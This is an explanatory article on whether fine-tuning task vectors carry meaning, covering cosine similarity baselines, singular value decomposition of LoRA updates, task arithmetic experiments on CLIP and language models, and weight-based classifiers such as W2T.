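# Whether fine-tuning task vectors carry meaning, and how they are read as vocabulary tokens

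## Task vectors, and what would count as meaning in them

A task vector is the difference between a neural network's weights after training on some task and its weights before that training. It is a long list of numbers that contains everything the training changed. Researchers use task vectors to compare trained models, to combine several models into one, and to remove abilities from a model. For a large model, the list has billions of entries, so nobody can read it directly. This raises two questions: whether training on related subjects moves the weights in related directions, and whether some procedure can turn the numbers into words that name what the model learned.

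### Weights, layers and fine-tuning

A network's weights are the adjustable numbers in its formulas. Most of them are in matrices, and a matrix W turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. Pre-training sets the weights by training on a very large, general dataset. Fine-tuning starts from those weights and continues training on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as toxic comments or photographs of traffic signs.

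Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. A stack of layers then changes that vector by adding to it. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the step at layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + m_ℓ + Σ_j a_{ℓj}

Here a_{ℓj} is the output of attention head j, a component that brings in information from other token positions, and m_ℓ is the output of a multilayer perceptron, a small network that processes each position separately. The running sum h is the residual stream. Because the layers only add to it, its vectors have the same number of entries throughout the model (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta). The model's last matrix, the unembedding matrix, turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary token, and researchers can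 also apply it to earlier vectors. These vectors are activations, which the model computes afresh for each input, while the weights stay the same.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each original matrix W unchanged and trains only an addition to it, ΔW = BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026) adapted a model of video, sound and text to predict human brain activity during films. Their LoRA adapter had 8.91 million weights. Full fine-tuning of the same part of the model changed about 20 billion weights and predicted no better.

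### The task vector and the cosine

The definition comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. With θ_pre for the pre-trained weights and θ_ft for the fine-tuned ones, the task vector is

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

One can multiply the task vector τ by a number λ and add the result to the weights θ of any model with the same architecture: θ_new = θ + λτ. A negative λ moves the model away from the task.

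Take a toy model with three weights, θ_pre = (0.5, −1.0, 2.0). Fine-tuning on one task gives (0.8, −0.6, 2.0), and fine-tuning on another gives (0.9, −1.0, 2.3). The task vectors are then (0.3, 0.4, 0) and (0.4, 0, 0.3). The usual measure of how far two such vectors agree is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(τ₁, τ₂) = (τ₁ · τ₂) / (‖τ₁‖ ‖τ₂‖)

The dot product in the numerator is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.12. Each vector has length 0.5, so the cosine is 0.12 / 0.25 = 0.48, an angle of about 61 degrees. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular. Without subtracting θ_pre, the two lists of fine-tuned weights have a cosine of 0.99, because both still consist mostly of θ_pre.

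In high dimensions, a cosine near zero shows little on its own, because random vectors are also nearly perpendicular. Two random vectors with d entries have a cosine of typical size 1/√d, which is about 0.09 for 128 entries and 0.00003 for a billion. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) gives an example from activations with 128 entries. In several layers, the direction that mattered for unfamiliar tasks was exactly as close to perpendicular to the familiar tasks as a random direction would be, yet it was causally necessary for the model's performance and a random direction was not.

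The same low baseline means that a cosine of 0.05 between two task vectors with a billion entries each is far above chance. But the cosine alone doesn't show what the vectors have in common, which may be the subject of the tasks or something about how the training ran.

Different weights can also compute the same function, as *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons with incoming weights 3 and 1 and outgoing weights 2 and 5, so that its output is 2g(3x) + 5g(x). Swapping the neurons along with their weights gives 5g(x) + 2g(3x), which is the same output, but the list of weights changes from (3, 1, 2, 5) to (1, 3, 5, 2), a difference of (−2, 2, 3, −3). A sizeable difference in weights can therefore leave behaviour unchanged. If two networks were trained from separate random starts, the order of their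 neurons is arbitrary, so comparing their weights entry by entry means very little. Ilharco and colleagues did arithmetic only on models that shared one pre-trained starting point.

### Singular value decomposition

The cosine boils millions of numbers down to one. To see what is inside a single weight update ΔW, researchers break it into simpler pieces by singular value decomposition:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

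Each piece has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ, called the singular value. An input along v comes out along u, multiplied by σ. The input directions are perpendicular to each other, as are the output directions, and the pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest.

For example, the matrix with top row (2, 2) and bottom row (−1, 1) maps the unit vector v₁ = (1, 1)/√2 to (2.83, 0). No other input of length 1 gives a longer output, so σ₁ is 2.83 and u₁ is (1, 0). The perpendicular input v₂ = (−1, 1)/√2 gives (0, 1.41), so σ₂ is 1.41 and u₂ is (0, 1). The first piece is the matrix with rows (2, 2) and (0, 0), the second has rows (0, 0) and (−1, 1), and they add up to the original. The squared entries sum to 10 in the original and 8 in the first piece, so the first piece alone keeps 80 per cent of the update by this measure.

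Later work calls these u and v task singular vectors. If ΔW belongs to a matrix whose output goes into the residual stream, each u is the same kind of vector as h, so the unembedding matrix can be applied to it. The sign of u is arbitrary, because flipping both u and v leaves the piece unchanged, so the decomposition does not determine whether u or −u stands for "more of the task".

The decomposition can also show agreement that the overall cosine hides. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters for Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on mathematics solutions, then repeated the same training with a different random seed. The two updates had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.36, depending on the learning rate (the size of the training steps). Agreement between their strongest output directions was 0.99, but agreement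 between their input directions was as low as 0.07. For two updates of one piece each, the overall cosine is exactly the product of the output agreement and the input agreement, so low agreement on either side is enough to bring it close to zero.

The mismatch comes from how LoRA forms its update, BA. Every row of BA is a weighted sum of the rows of A. A starts as random numbers and changes little during training, so each seed confines the update to its own random set of input directions.

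### Two things with the same name

*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) uses the term in a different sense, as a footnote acknowledges. The paper is about in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", for example, the model answers "Yellow". The researchers ran the model on the examples followed by a dummy query and copied the activation at the last arrow, at a middle layer. They then ran it on a real query with no examples and inserted the copied activation at the same place. Across 18 simple tasks, the model kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy it had with the examples present. Without the copied activation, it reached 10 to 20 per cent.

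Todd and colleagues found a similar vector by a different method. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, they identified the attention heads whose outputs did most to restore the right answer on prompts with scrambled examples. They averaged the output of each of the top ten heads over many prompts for one task, then summed the averages. Adding this "function vector" while the model processed prompts without examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent.

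From here on, "task vector" alone means the weight difference, and the activation is called an in-context task vector. The weight difference has as many entries as the model has weights and affects every input, while the in-context vector has a few thousand entries and acts at one layer and one position, for one prompt. The weight difference comes from training, which may teach the model to do something it could not do before. The in-context vector seems mostly to trigger abilities the model already has. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) found in six models that such vectors worked mainly on tasks where the model already had some accuracy without examples (correlations of 0.72 to 0.87).

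A finding about in-context task vectors is therefore at most a reason to look for the same thing in weight differences, and vice versa. Weight differences are also harder to read as vocabulary tokens. An in-context task vector is already in the residual stream, so the unembedding matrix can be applied to it directly. A weight difference has the wrong shape, so a researcher must first derive a residual-stream vector from it, either an output direction u or the change in activations that fine-tuning causes on some input.

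### Four claims

To say that task vectors have "meaningful structure" may be to make any of four claims.

- Similarity: vectors for related tasks have higher cosines than vectors for unrelated tasks.
- Identification: the vector alone is enough to tell which task produced it.
- Verbalisation: some procedure turns the vector into words that describe the task.
- Control: moving the model along the vector changes the behaviour that belongs to the task, and leaves other behaviour mostly alone.

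It is tempting to take evidence for one of these as evidence for the rest, but they come apart in practice.

Task vectors can control a model's behavior in nearly the same way without being similar to each other. Ying and colleagues trained their brain-prediction adapter with 15 seeds, keeping the task, data and starting model the same. Any two of the updates had an average cosine of only 0.026, but the changes that two adapters made to the model's predictions correlated at 0.934. Agreement rose from 0.151 at the output of a single adapted module to 0.860 at the layer from which they took the predictions. They conclude that adapters should be compared by their activations rather than their weights, which seems right for LoRA with independent random starts. If the same task can produce nearly perpendicular vectors, a low cosine between the vectors for two tasks is no evidence that the tasks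 are unrelated.

A high cosine between two task vectors doesn't show that the tasks are related either. *ACLArena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained one model on mathematics, search, e-commerce and instruction-following in turn. When a separate model was trained on each task, the four models' weights moved in clearly distinct directions. In the sequence, though, the difference between any later checkpoint and the base model includes the changes from all the earlier stages. Suppose the earlier stages moved the weights by (5, 0) and the next stage adds (0, 1). The two checkpoints' task vectors, (5, 0) and (5, 1), have a cosine of 0.98, even though the new change is perpendicular to the earlier one. Researchers can avoid this by training a separate model on each task from the same starting weights, or by comparing only what each stage added.

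A task vector can be identifiable without being similar to the vectors of related tasks. If every task had its own direction, perpendicular to all the others and stable from run to run, a new vector would be easy to label, but the cosines would not show which tasks were related. If two related tasks had the same vector, their similarity would be perfect, but nobody could tell which task had produced it. A classifier may also label vectors correctly by using something other than their subject. Nikolich and colleagues found that raising the learning rate tenfold made the update roughly three times as long and changed its direction, giving it a cosine of about 0.55 with the original. If somebody had trained all the legal adapters at one rate and all the medical ones at another, a classifier could sort them accurately by length alone, without finding anything about law or medicine that one could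 put into words or use to change the model.

Experiments on in-context vectors show most clearly that finding fitting words in a vector is separate from finding that the vector works. Todd and colleagues took the function vector for antonyms, which gave 48.2 per cent accuracy, and built a second vector that matched its 100 highest-scoring vocabulary tokens almost perfectly. The second vector gave only 4.8 per cent accuracy. Their English-to-French vector gave 44.7 per cent accuracy even though its top tokens were nonsense. Nadaf also found nonsense tokens in vectors that worked more than 90 per cent of the time. These vectors are activations, so the results don't settle the matter for weight differences.

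Adding τ to the pre-trained model with λ = 1 is not an informative test of control, because it gives back the fine-tuned model by definition. The informative experiments subtract the vector, combine it with others or add it to a different model. They also need a comparison with an arbitrary change of equal size, which is why Ilharco and colleagues ran random vectors alongside their subtractions. Verbalisation needs a different comparison, because a person who already knows the task will find something relevant in almost any list of tokens, and some tokens may turn up after any fine-tuning. Comparing the list with one from a neutral control, a model fine-tuned in the same way on data without the task, shows which words are due to the task.

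## Similar image tasks give similar task vectors

The claim that related tasks have similar task vectors comes from one figure by Ilharco and colleagues. They fine-tuned CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, on eight image datasets. They computed the cosine between every pair of resulting task vectors.

CLIP classifies an image by turning it into a vector and choosing the class name whose vector is closest. Ilharco and colleagues froze the class-name vectors and trained the image encoder for 2,000 steps on each of eight datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs. GTSRB contains German traffic signs, and EuroSAT and RESISC45 show land from above. Cars contains car models, DTD contains textures, and SUN397 contains scenes such as churches and towers.

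Most of the 28 pairs of task vectors were close to perpendicular. The largest cosines were among MNIST, SVHN and GTSRB, and between EuroSAT and RESISC45. Ilharco and colleagues attribute the similarity in the first group to digit recognition, which is also needed to read many of the traffic signs in GTSRB, and the similarity in the second to satellite imagery.

The pattern also holds on other versions of CLIP. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task Vector Bases*, fine-tuned an open reproduction of the model on the same eight datasets and clustered the task vectors by their cosines. The algorithm grouped MNIST with SVHN and GTSRB, paired EuroSAT with RESISC45, and left each of the other three on its own. There are 560 ways to pick a group of three and a separate pair from eight tasks, so the agreement with the earlier pattern is unlikely to be luck.

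Even similar tasks have task vectors that are far from parallel. In a worked example, Zeng and colleagues take 0.2 as a reasonable upper limit for the cosine between task vectors, which is an angle of about 78 degrees.

### The chance level

The cosine of two random vectors in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d in size. If we rotate the axes so that the first vector lies along the first axis, and scale the second vector to length 1, the cosine is the second vector's first entry. The squares of that vector's d entries add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d. Symmetry also gives each entry a mean of zero, so the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√d.

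The image encoder of the smallest CLIP model in these experiments has roughly 87 million weights, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.0001. A cosine of 0.02, or 89 degrees, is almost 190 standard deviations above zero. By this measure, nearly any cosine large enough to see on a plot is significant.

But the calculation assumes that two training runs have nothing in common, and these runs had a lot in common, including weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. With the settings of Ilharco and colleagues, weight decay removes about 0.1 per cent of each pre-trained weight over the whole run, whatever the task. Zeng and colleagues found that their task vectors were roughly 0.5 per cent as long as the pre-trained weights. If the two set-ups are comparable, weight decay gives every task vector a shared component, pointing back towards zero, that is about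 a fifth of the vector's length. If two vectors share a component that is a fraction s of each one's length and are otherwise perpendicular, their cosine is s². So weight decay alone would produce a cosine of about 0.04 between any two tasks, twice the 0.02 that looked so significant. This is a rough estimate, because it mixes two experiments and ignores any push from the training data in the opposite direction.

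Uneven gradients also raise the chance level. Some weights receive large updates in any fine-tuning run, so the effective number of dimensions is smaller than the number of weights. If s_i is the typical size of the update to weight i, the standard deviation becomes approximately

√(Σ s_i⁴) / Σ s_i²

If 1 per cent of the 87 million weights get updates ten times as large as the rest, the standard deviation rises from 0.0001 to 0.0005. That is still far below 0.02, so uneven update sizes matter less than a shared direction.

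The most important condition for this similarity is that the task vectors come from the same pre-trained model. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two separately pre-trained CLIP models on the same datasets, and the cosines between the first model's vectors and the second's were all very low. Comparing tasks across pre-trained models therefore requires measuring what the models do instead of comparing their weights.

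### Subject or image format

Weight decay and a common starting point affect every pair of tasks, so they can't explain why MNIST is closer to SVHN than to Cars. The explanation must be something that differs between those two pairs, but it isn't necessarily the subject of the images.

MNIST, SVHN and GTSRB all consist of small, tightly cropped pictures of a symbol, whereas CLIP learned mostly from ordinary web images. Fine-tuning on any of the three would train the encoder to handle small, blurry input. EuroSAT and RESISC45 both consist of images taken from above. MNIST and SVHN also have the same ten class names, so fine-tuning on either moves the image encoder's outputs towards nearly the same ten frozen text vectors.

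Zeng and colleagues computed the cosines at several points during training and found that MNIST was already grouped with SVHN, and EuroSAT with RESISC45, after a single batch of images. The similarity arises because the datasets in each pair call for similar corrections to the same pre-trained network. It can hardly reflect an acquired skill, since the models had learned almost nothing by then. GTSRB joined the digit group only after at least one full pass through the data. That fits the digit explanation better than one based on image format, which had been the same from the first batch.

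Separating subject from format would take further training runs:

- Repeated seeds. Training on MNIST several times, with the images in a different order each time, shows how high the cosine gets when the task is identical. If two MNIST runs have a cosine of 0.9, then 0.2 between MNIST and SVHN is modest. If they reach only 0.25, it is close to the maximum. For LoRA adapters the maximum can be tiny, as the average of 0.026 that Ying and colleagues measured on a single task shows.
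- Shuffled labels. Training on MNIST images with random digit labels keeps the image format and the class names but removes the task. If the resulting vector is still close to SVHN's, digit recognition is not the reason.
- Matched formats. Fashion-MNIST contains clothes in the same small grey format as MNIST. If its vector is as close to MNIST's as SVHN's is, the format is doing the work.

The published matrices have one vector per dataset and starting model, all from correctly labelled data, so they leave the question open.

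In text tasks, similarity between task vectors may reflect the tasks' format rather than their subject. Zeng and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, on 70 classification tasks. When their algorithm sorted the vectors into three clusters, it divided them mainly by the number of sentences in the input. One cluster contained single-sentence tasks and multiple-choice questions, another contained two-sentence tasks, and the third was for telling AI-written from human text. Groups such as topic classification and sentiment appeared only with ten clusters. The prompt templates also differed with the number of sentences. Zeng and colleagues argue that the clusters come from the tasks themselves and not just from the prompts, but the number of input sentences is part of a task's format, not its subject.

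### Subtracting a task vector

Cosines only describe where the vectors point. To find out whether a vector affects its own task in particular, Ilharco and colleagues subtracted it from the pre-trained weights and measured what the model lost. On the largest CLIP model, ViT-L/14, this gave the following average accuracies:

| Model | Eight target tasks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 64.8% | 75.5% |
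| Minus the task vector | 19.0% | 72.9% |
| Minus a random vector of equal size | 60.9% | 72.9% |

ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of everyday objects, served as the control task. The researchers gave the random vector the same length as the task vector in each layer.

The small loss on ImageNet is partly by design, because each vector was scaled by the largest factor, up to 1, at which the model kept at least 95 per cent of its original ImageNet accuracy. In the last two rows, both changes reduced ImageNet accuracy by the same amount, but the task vector lowered accuracy on the target tasks by 45.8 points, while the random vector lowered it by 3.9. The direction of the task vector therefore matters, not just its size.

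On MNIST, accuracy fell from 76.4 to 2.7 per cent. Guessing among ten digits would score about 10 per cent, so the model could presumably still tell digits apart to some extent but now favoured wrong answers. On SUN397, accuracy fell only from 68.3 to 50.8 per cent. That result barely changed when the researchers removed the overlapping classes from ImageNet, which they did to check whether the overlap had limited how far they could scale the vector.

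The same method worked on text. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent, with little loss in the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Using a random vector instead left the share at 4.8 per cent.

These experiments are good evidence for control, in the sense of the previous section. They are weaker evidence about similarity, because a random vector doesn't come from training. A stricter baseline would subtract another task's vector, such as the one for Cars, and test the model on MNIST.

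Zeng and colleagues come closer to this. Subtracting the MNIST vector reduced MNIST accuracy to 15.7 per cent. Subtracting the average of the MNIST and SVHN vectors reduced it further, to 10.4 per cent, but subtracting the average of MNIST, SVHN and the two satellite vectors reduced it only to 20.6 per cent. So including the SVHN vector helped to remove MNIST and including the satellite vectors hindered it, as their cosines would suggest. However, combining the MNIST and SVHN vectors worked better than using the MNIST vector alone for only two of the six ways of combining vectors that they tried.

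In another test, they added the combined MNIST and SVHN vector to the pre-trained model. Accuracy on traffic signs rose from 36.5 to 42.0 per cent without any training on traffic signs, while accuracy on texture recognition, which is unrelated to the stored vectors, hardly changed under any method. Similar vectors therefore overlap somewhat in function, but the gain is small. Ilharco and colleagues reached 98.5 per cent by fine-tuning a CLIP model of the same size on traffic signs.

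### Analogies between tasks

If task vectors contain separable parts, it should be possible to recombine them. Ilharco and colleagues tested this with analogies. Suppose one has labelled reviews from Amazon, which say whether each review is positive or negative, but only unlabelled reviews from Yelp. The estimated vector for judging Yelp reviews is

τ(Yelp, sentiment) ≈ τ(Amazon, sentiment) + τ(Yelp, text) − τ(Amazon, text)

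where the "text" vectors come from training a model to predict the words of the reviews, without labels. The difference between the last two should represent the change from Amazon's language to Yelp's.

They tried this with three sizes of T5, a language model from Google, both from Yelp to Amazon and from Amazon to Yelp. All six results were better than using the other site's sentiment vector alone, by 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points. The largest gain was for T5-base on Amazon reviews, where accuracy was 92.7 per cent, compared with 90.8 per cent for the model trained on Yelp labels and 93.2 per cent for one trained on Amazon labels. The smallest gains may come from tuning, because the method has separate scaling factors for the sentiment vector and the two text vectors, and so has more settings to adjust than the model it is compared with.

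The image version combined real photographs and sketches. To recognise sketches of lions, for example, one adds the difference between the "real lion" and "real dog" vectors to the "sketch dog" vector. The experiment used many classes in each group. The method raised accuracy by an average of 3.4 percentage points over the pre-trained model, roughly as much as collecting a hundred labelled examples would. Comparing it with the "sketch dog" vector alone would be a more demanding test, since training on sketches of dogs may already help with sketches of lions.

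Analogies are better evidence than cosines in one respect, because subtracting one task vector from another cancels whatever the two runs share, including the effect of weight decay. If the remaining difference still improves a third task in the expected way, it must contain something about the domain or the classes. But the gains are modest, and although they show that the parts can be recombined, they don't show that anyone could identify those parts by looking at the vector.

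### The same tasks with different cosines

If cosines measured how related two tasks are, they shouldn't depend much on how one trains the models. They do.

Jin, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only*, used the same eight datasets but trained only the matrices in CLIP's attention modules. The task vectors were closer to perpendicular than with full fine-tuning. Chance alone would predict the opposite, because random cosines should be larger when fewer weights are trained. The individual models still averaged 89.6 per cent accuracy on the smallest CLIP, compared with 90.2 per cent for the fully fine-tuned models of Ilharco and colleagues. Because the datasets were the same, the extra similarity under full fine-tuning must depend on which weights were trained.

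The new vectors also combined better. When Jin and colleagues added all eight to the pre-trained model, average accuracy was 78.4 per cent, compared with 70.0 per cent for vectors from full fine-tuning. The evidence that the lower cosines caused this gain is mixed, though Ilharco and colleagues had speculated that near-perpendicular vectors interfere less with each other. Training the matrices of the multilayer perceptrons as well still gave 76.5 per cent, so most of the gain doesn't depend on restricting training to attention.

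A theoretical result by Zeng and colleagues also gives the cosine a minor role. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the extra loss on a task after merging is at most

L × C × (1 + ε)

where L measures how sharply the loss curves around the fine-tuned model, C is the largest squared length of any task vector, and ε is the largest cosine, ignoring sign. Raising ε from 0 to 0.2 raises this limit by only a fifth, while doubling the squared length doubles it. As an upper limit it can't settle what happened in a particular experiment, but it does suggest that the lengths of the vectors deserve as much attention as their angles.

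The order of training can change the cosines even more. Wang and colleagues trained a model on four tasks in turn. When measured from the base model, the vectors after the last two stages, e-commerce and instruction-following, had a cosine of 0.98. Search had a cosine of about 0.57 with both of them and 0.22 with mathematics, while mathematics had about 0.08 with the last two. The last two vectors were so similar because the final stage added only a small change to the large one already made by earlier stages, but a reader who didn't know the training order might conclude that e-commerce and instruction-following are almost the same task.

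When the researchers isolated the change that reinforcement learning (training on rewards for good answers) made at each stage, every cosine was between -0.004 and 0.004. They conclude that each task has an essentially independent direction. However, this comparison omits the training on worked examples that came before reinforcement learning in the search and e-commerce stages. That training taught the model the format for calling external tools, which is what the two tasks most obviously share.

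The random-vector baseline doesn't help here either. For a model with 8 billion weights, the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of about 0.00001, so even a cosine of 0.004 would be more than 300 standard deviations from zero. The same cosine can count as "essentially independent" or as overwhelmingly significant, depending on the baseline.

The tasks affected each other even though their updates were nearly perpendicular. Training on mathematics raised accuracy on a set of search questions from 13.3 to 22.0 per cent before the model had any training in search.

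### Weight similarity and transfer between games

The most direct way to test whether similar vectors mean related skills is to train a model on one task and measure its performance on another. Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues (2026) did this in *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games*. They fully fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open language model, for each of 15 roles in nine games, using 585 game transcripts per role.

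Besides the cosine, they measured how far two updates respond to the same inputs. For each weight matrix, they took the five strongest input directions of each update by singular value decomposition. The overlap of two sets of directions V_A and V_B is

overlap = (1/5) × (sum of the squared entries of V_AᵀV_B)

The overlap between the two sets of directions is 1 if they span the same space and 0 if they are perpendicular. For random directions, it averages 5 divided by the number of input dimensions, which comes to 0.0015 across the matrices studied.

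The updates for two roles in the same game had an average overlap of 0.406, compared with 0.239 for roles in different games. The different-game average is about 160 times the chance level, and it is a much better baseline than chance because it reflects everything that any two of these training runs share. The same-game average was 1.7 times as high as this baseline, and it was higher at all 96 places in the model where the updates were compared.

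So the weights do carry a recognisable trace of the game. But the researchers found almost no connection between similarity and transfer. Their table gives five pairs, with changes in playing quality in points out of 100:

| Task A | Task B | Cosine | Overlap | Effect on B of training on A | Effect on A of training on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a grid for a partner to draw | Find out whether two players have the same grid | 0.129 | 0.447 | +10.0 | +6.9 |
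| Describe a grid for a partner to draw | Describe a grid for a partner to find | 0.023 | 0.165 | +20.0 | −12.9 |
| Describe a grid for a partner to draw | Find the grid a partner describes | 0.020 | 0.127 | 0.0 | +3.7 |
| Find out whether two players have the same grid | Find the grid a partner describes | 0.022 | 0.133 | +5.0 | −15.0 |
| Give clues in Taboo | Guess the word in Taboo | 0.074 | 0.357 | −13.3 | −12.5 |

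The two Taboo roles have similar updates, yet training on either one made the model worse at the other. Both roles come from the same transcripts, split by speaker, so the two models saw much the same words, which could explain the overlap without any shared skill. The two tasks in the second row both consist of describing a grid to a partner. If task vectors carry meaning, these two should be similar, but their overlap is below the average for different games.

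That row also shows a limit of cosine similarity that a better baseline wouldn't remove. Training on the drawing game improved performance on the other game by 20 points, but training on the other game made performance on the drawing game worse. The cosine between two task vectors is the same in either order, so it can't represent this asymmetry.

The transfer scores are noisy because the researchers set aside only 20 games per role for testing, so a 12-point difference may come from a handful of games. They describe the work as exploratory. Five pairs are also too few to rule out a weak link between similarity and transfer, but they do show that a high cosine between two task vectors doesn't guarantee that the tasks help each other.

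## Recognising a task from an adapter's weights

The cosine between two task vectors mostly reflects their largest components, so a small but consistent trace of the task may barely change it. A classifier trained on thousands of labelled task vectors can learn to detect that trace. Researchers usually run these experiments on LoRA adapters, because training thousands of them takes relatively little compute. A working classifier could also help identify the tasks of adapters shared online, many of which come with little record of their training data.

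### One update, many pairs of factors

A LoRA file stores the thin matrices B and A rather than their product, and many different pairs have the same product. If r is the adapter's rank and G is any invertible matrix with r rows and columns, then

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA

The model behaves identically with either pair. At rank 8, G has 64 entries that one can choose almost freely, and each adapted weight matrix can have a different G.

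At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a. Flipping the sign of both leaves their product, the update, unchanged. But if we join b and a into one list of numbers, the lists (b, a) and (−b, −a) have a cosine of −1, so two identical updates look like exact opposites. Rescaling also misleads the comparison. If b = (1, 2) and a = (3, 1), multiplying b by 10 and dividing a by 10 gives the same update, but the lists (1, 2, 3, 1) and (10, 20, 0.3, 0.1) have a cosine of only 0.59. Opposite updates can also look unrelated, since (b, a) and (b, −a) have a cosine of 0 when b and a have the same norm.

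The cosine between the updates themselves doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the products. It is also cheap to compute, since the dot product of two updates is

⟨B₁A₁, B₂A₂⟩ = trace(B₁ᵀB₂A₂A₁ᵀ)

and both B₁ᵀB₂ and A₂A₁ᵀ have only r rows and columns. The ambiguity is therefore a reason to distrust comparisons of raw factors, but not comparisons of LoRA task vectors. It matters most when B and A are the input to a neural network, which would have to learn that countless different-looking inputs are the same adapter.

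### How W2T removes the ambiguity

Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, convert each pair of factors into the singular value decomposition of BA before any learning starts. Every equivalent pair gives the same decomposition. The method, whose name is short for "weight-to-token", avoids building the full matrix:

1. Write B as Q_B R_B, where the columns of Q_B are perpendicular and have length 1, and R_B is a small r × r matrix. Write Aᵀ as Q_A R_A in the same way.
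2. Multiply the two small matrices to get M = R_B R_Aᵀ, so that BA = Q_B M Q_Aᵀ.
3. Find the singular value decomposition of M, which is Û Σ V̂ᵀ.
4. Take the columns of Q_B Û as the output directions u, the columns of Q_A V̂ as the input directions v, and the entries of Σ as the singular values σ.

In the rank-1 example, the original factors and the rescaled ones both give u = (0.45, 0.89), v = (0.95, 0.32) and σ = 7.07. A fixed sign rule determines whether to use (u, v) or (−u, −v). On real adapters, the procedure took 0.78 milliseconds, while decomposing the full matrix took 73 milliseconds.

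Each piece (u, v, σ) then becomes one input token for a small transformer. The transformer combines the pieces within each weight matrix, emphasising those with larger singular values, and then combines the results into a single vector for the whole adapter, called its embedding.

The decomposition doesn't remove the random input directions that each seed gives a LoRA update, because those are a real difference between updates.

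### W2T's three tests

The first test was to predict attributes of an adapter's training data. Han and colleagues built three collections of adapters, two for the image generator Stable Diffusion and one for Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen adapter with the attribute gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

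| Collection | Each adapter's training data | Labels | W2T | GLNet | Best network on raw factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 10,177 adapters | 21 photographs of one celebrity | 40 facial attributes | 0.896 | 0.895 | 0.607 |
| CUB, 11,788 adapters | One photograph of a bird | 312 bird attributes | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.504 |
| GoEmotions, 20,000 adapters | One short comment | 28 emotions | 0.613 | 0.478 | 0.518 |

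GLNet is an earlier network whose layers are built to handle the factor ambiguity. It matches W2T on faces, which suggests that handling the ambiguity matters more there than the rest of W2T's architecture. When W2T received the raw factors without the decomposition step, its performance on CelebA fell close to that of the raw-factor networks.

The training recipe is an unlikely explanation for these results. Learning rates varied thirtyfold within each image collection and sixtyfold within the language collection. If the researchers chose the settings without regard to the labels, a classifier can't infer the labels from them. All adapters in a collection were also trained on the same number of examples. The length of the update is harder to rule out, because some photographs may change the model more than others, and the paper reports no classifier that uses length alone.

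In one of the paper's comparisons, W2T reached 96.4 per cent accuracy on whether a person wears a necklace, while the best image-recognition model reached 89.0 per cent. The gap is less impressive than it looks, because W2T's label is a majority vote over 21 photographs of one person. Few people wear a necklace in most of their pictures, so a classifier that always answered "no" would probably score well too. The researchers say that the comparison is not direct.

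In the second test, W2T predicted how well an adapter performs. The researchers trained 10,000 adapters on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, with different learning rates, numbers of passes through the data and rates of dropout (randomly switching off parts of the adapter during training). W2T's predictions of accuracy were off by 0.32 percentage points on average, compared with 0.43 for GLNet and 0.77 for the best raw-factor network. However, all 10,000 adapters learned the same task, so this test doesn't measure whether W2T can recognise tasks. The training settings are the most obvious reason for the differences in accuracy, and W2T's predictions may reflect how hard and how long each adapter was trained. Comparing them with predictions based on the settings, or on the length of the update, would show how much other information W2T uses.

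The third test comes closest to measuring whether similar adapters have similar tasks. The researchers assembled a pool of 1,296 adapters trained on four datasets, then trained 600 query adapters on between 1 and 256 examples from the same datasets. For each query, they ranked the pool by similarity of embeddings, using the encoder from the ARC-Easy test without further training. As a baseline, they ranked the pool by the cosine similarity between raw LoRA weights.

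The score is 100 if the top ten results all share the query's task, and matches near the top count more. Each task makes up about a quarter of the pool, so a random ranking would score about 25.

| Task | W2T | GLNet | Raw cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 99.1 | 77.8 | 39.9 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 50.8 | 0.0 | 45.2 |
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 25.0 | 16.7 | 33.4 |
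| MBPP (short Python programs) | 88.0 | 81.4 | 24.4 |
| Average | 65.7 | 44.0 | 35.7 |

W2T is far better than the raw cosine on average, but on GSM8K it does no better than chance, while the raw cosine does beat chance. Han and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between GSM8K and the science questions they trained the encoder on. That explanation also fits W2T's near-perfect score on ARC-Challenge, which has the same kind of questions as ARC-Easy, but it doesn't fit the high score on Python programs.

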